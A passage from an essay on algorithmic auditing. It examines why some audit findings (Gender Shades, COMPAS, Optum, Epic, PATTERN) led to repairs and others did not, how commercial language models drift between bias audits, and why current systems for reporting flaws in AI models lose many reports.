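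Publicly naming a company probably works best when its customers can easily leave. A programmer who distrusted IBM's gender labels could send the same photographs to Microsoft. But a hospital is unlikely to replace its whole health-record system because of one bad sepsis model, and a defendant has no say in which risk score a court uses.

Press attention has a similarly mixed record. Birhane and colleagues judged that audits by journalists had more impact than any other kind they examined. Such audits led to the end of an algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities when allocating donated livers. They also led to a settlement in which the Justice Department made Facebook stop using one of its advertising tools for housing.

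However, their comparison favours journalism, because it sets two of the most prominent investigative outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, against academic papers from computing conferences and similar collections, whether or not those papers were well known. Their search also did not cover the journals that published the Optum and Epic studies. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS probably received as much attention as any other finding in the table, but it led to no known fix.

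In coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, the researcher tells the vendor about a flaw before publishing it, which gives the vendor time to prepare a fix. Gender Shades followed this practice, and IBM had a new version ready soon after the results became public. But secrecy can also make it easier to leave a flaw unfixed. When British police chiefs undid their own fix, the public did not yet know of the bias, so hardly anyone outside government could object.

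American accounting rules deal with this problem by making secrecy conditional on repair. As Raji, Xu and colleagues explain in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), the board that inspects accounting firms does not publish the defects it finds if the firm corrects them within 12 months.

This arrangement works only for flaws that the vendor can repair. Northpointe, for example, could not have satisfied both definitions of fairness even with more notice.

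### Access and the power to order changes

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes in other fields, including inspections of nursing homes, children's products, organic food and company accounts. All 13 gave auditors access to information that the public could not see. In 12, the auditor could recommend or require changes, but only four required anyone to publish the results.

In nine of the schemes, the organisation under audit chose and paid the auditor, which tends to make auditors lenient. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the companies they inspected did.

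Outside auditors of AI systems are independent but usually have little access to them. Raji and colleagues consider this lack of access the biggest weakness of AI auditing. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising system, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Even a cooperative company may lack the records an auditor needs. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often see documentation as time-consuming and optional, because they work quickly and on several projects at once.

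Access helps explain what each audit could find. External researchers can often only send inputs to a system and examine the outputs, as Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). That was enough to find the errors in gender labels and confirm the improvement, but not to establish what had caused them. Obermeyer's team and PATTERN's reviewers could see more of how the systems worked, so they found causes as well as errors. But Optum's remedy apparently did not reach customers, even though Obermeyer's team had good access.

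Outsiders also need to be able to audit a system more than once. According to Raji and colleagues, repeated audits revealed that discrimination in Facebook's job and housing advertisements continued after the company had said it would stop.

Authorities with the power to order changes have not always used it to fix flaws. The attorney general replaced PATTERN's faulty weights, but the FDA has not visibly enforced its rules against Epic, and British police chiefs reversed a fix to the threshold they controlled.

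An order seems to help most when it specifies the change and comes from someone who won't bear the burden of making it. The settlement restricting Detroit's facial recognition searches has both features, since it specifies what officers may not do and a court can enforce it.

Public bodies can also respond to a finding without ordering a fix. Raji and colleagues say that before Gender Shades, NIST's regular tests of face recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups. Once NIST published those differences, buyers could use them to compare products, whatever vendors thought of the original study.

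### The cost of repair

The findings that were acted on differed from the others more in how burdensome the fix was than in publicity or access. The gender classifiers and PATTERN's code were fairly easy to correct, and customers of the face-analysis services had to do almost nothing. By contrast, the higher British threshold removed most of the matches detectives were used to getting, and the available ways of equalising COMPAS's error rates would have had serious drawbacks for courts.

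Epic's second model falls in between, because much of the work falls on each hospital, which may explain why many were slow to switch.

Optum is the main exception, since its remedy looked cheap but apparently never reached customers. Legal risk may be the reason, but that explanation comes after the fact. Hindsight also affects the other judgements about cost, because a repair tends to look cheap once someone has made it.

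Whether an organization accepts the measure seems to matter less. Amazon disputed the re-audit, but the gap in its gender classification nearly disappeared. British police chiefs accepted the laboratory's finding and still went back to the old setting. Vendors also have more reason to dispute a measure when accepting it would mean an expensive repair, so their disagreement may partly reflect that cost.

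### Arguments against relying on repair

If vendors fix mainly what auditors measure, as Microsoft and Amazon may have done with gender labels, a re-audit can make their systems look better than they are. Inspectors in other fields face the same difficulty. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated cleanliness higher during inspection periods.

Bandy adds that an auditor can almost always find some statistic that suggests a system is unfair, and a company can find one that suggests the opposite. He recommends that auditors justify what they compare the system with and choose robust, transparent measures.

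Birhane and colleagues advise auditors to be specific, but they acknowledge that a narrow audit can obscure wider problems. A precise audit is more likely to get a response, but the response may be just as narrow. Auditors could keep some test material secret and vary the tasks between audits, although that would make their results harder for others to reproduce.

A good test result can also mislead people about what the test did not measure. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, claimed that a test using the ACLU's method showed it to be 100% accurate across all demographic groups. Raji and colleagues point out that this did not address the legal challenges over where Clearview got its photographs of people.

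HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. According to Raji and colleagues, the audit reviewed the documentation for just one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings. Birhane and colleagues report that the company stopped analysing applicants' faces only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

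The danger is greatest when the company decides what the auditor may examine, which companies did not do in most of the studies behind the table. But a vendor can also use an independent critic's method to run the test itself, as Clearview did.

Some critics think that asking for repairs distracts from the question of whether to use a system at all. Bandy argues that when an algorithm informs an already oppressive process, the aim should be to abolish it, and he applies this to parts of American criminal justice. He cites a satirical paper that proposes a "fair, accountable, and transparent" algorithm for choosing which elderly people to turn into nutrient slurry, a system that would be unacceptable however low its error rates were.

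Birhane and colleagues add that audits are poorly suited to some harms, such as the chilling effect of surveillance. A face search that made no mistakes could still discourage people from going to a protest. Campaigners who ask for a system to be withdrawn sometimes succeed. For example, the British legal group Foxglove helped to stop the Home Office from using an algorithm to sort visa applications.

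When a tool is withdrawn, someone still has to make the decision. If courts stopped using COMPAS, judges would still have to guess who might reoffend, and their errors might be harder to measure. Audit evidence is useful whether people want a tool withdrawn or repaired, because a high error rate can support either demand.

### Language models that change under the same name

Companies that use large language models often rent them as an online service and never hold a copy. This should make quick fixes easier, since customers have nothing to install. But the provider can also change the model for other reasons, so an old audit may describe a version that no longer exists.

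Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same bias audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much. Within each comparison, the business pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The names suggested different genders and origins, and the universities were either elite, such as Harvard, or less prestigious, such as the University of Utah. Each run gave a model 216 founder profiles, 25 times each, and the runs totalled 248,400 requests over 13 months.

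Only one of the four models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way a year later. Its pattern of bias had changed, even though it received the same text both times. The extra money it offered founders from elite universities fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and a clear preference for French names over white American ones disappeared. Five weeks later the preference for elite universities had hardly changed, which suggests the change over the year was more than random variation.

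There is good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but weaker evidence that any one part of it did. In the strictest analysis, which accounts for the study's use of only 36 founder names, the effects had changed as a group. No single change was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The 2025 responses also don't record which model produced them, so Facchini has to rely on the code used at the time to identify it.

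The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs that used the original pitch, across all five providers, but its form varied. DeepSeek's older model was 7 percentage points more likely to fund founders from elite universities than other founders, and its successor was 33 points more likely. Among founders who got funding, the elite advantage fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who looked only at those amounts would have reported an improvement.

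Facchini cites a similar shift in ride-hailing. After the platforms changed what drivers could see about a request, researchers no longer found discrimination in drivers' initial responses, but they did find it in later cancellations.

These results make it harder to attribute a fix to a published finding. GPT-4.1's preference for elite universities shrank by about a fifth, but nothing suggests that OpenAI was responding to the audit. The same preference in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, although the model's name did not change. A provider that had done nothing about the bias could therefore look responsive or negligent, depending on when auditors repeated their test. Repeating the test once after a short interval, as Facchini did, gives a rough idea of how much a model's preference varies without a fix.

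Customers may get little warning of a change. Facchini found that providers' stated notice periods for retiring their standard models ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of a retirement when their documentation said six, although OpenAI's policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change it announced in a changelog but did not indicate in the model's responses. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software as evidence for up to a year.

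Facchini recommends testing a whole family of models, labelling every response with the version that produced it, and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. Testing a family makes sense for a widespread bias like the preference for elite universities, which Facchini chose partly because it was large and common. Smaller biases may carry over less reliably from one model to the next.

Vadlamani and colleagues propose continuous monitoring. An organisation would set a limit on a measure such as the difference in error rates between two groups, and keep estimating the risk that the system had exceeded it. This could catch a change much sooner than a yearly audit. But the parties would still have to agree on what to measure, which the two sides in the COMPAS dispute never did.

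### Why reports of flaws get lost

Someone who finds a flaw in a language model also has to get the finding to a person who can fix it. Longpre and colleagues write that flaw reporting for AI "is not working at present". Of the 12 reporting systems they compared, some take only security vulnerabilities, while others take incidents that have already happened. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, in which someone manipulates a model through the text it receives, but its vulnerability programme covers only three.

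Only three of the 12 reporting systems accept anonymous reports. Their forms range from seven fields to 53, so a researcher who wants to warn several organisations has to fill in a different form for each. Reporting some flaws is also legally risky. If a model produces sexual images of children, keeping or sending the evidence may be a crime, and few of the reporting systems explain what to do.

Reports that do arrive may lack the details a developer needs to reproduce the flaw. These include the model's version and whether the user reached the model through a website, a direct connection or another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open-ended box. The name is not enough because, as Facchini's results suggest, the model may behave differently by the time someone reads the report.

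The failure to pass reports on matters most when a flaw affects several companies' models. In such cases, publication has an advantage over private reporting. A private report to Optum, for example, would not have alerted the other companies whose programs predicted costs.

Longpre and colleagues have built a single form, FLARE-AI, to deal with these problems. It has six required questions and up to 30 fields in all. It produces a standard report users can send to many developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, and the designers then removed some sources of confusion.

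There is no evidence yet on whether the FLARE-AI form leads to more reports or faster fixes, and developers can still ignore the reports they receive. The EU's AI Act is beginning to require some incident reports, but FLARE-AI does not format its reports for regulators.
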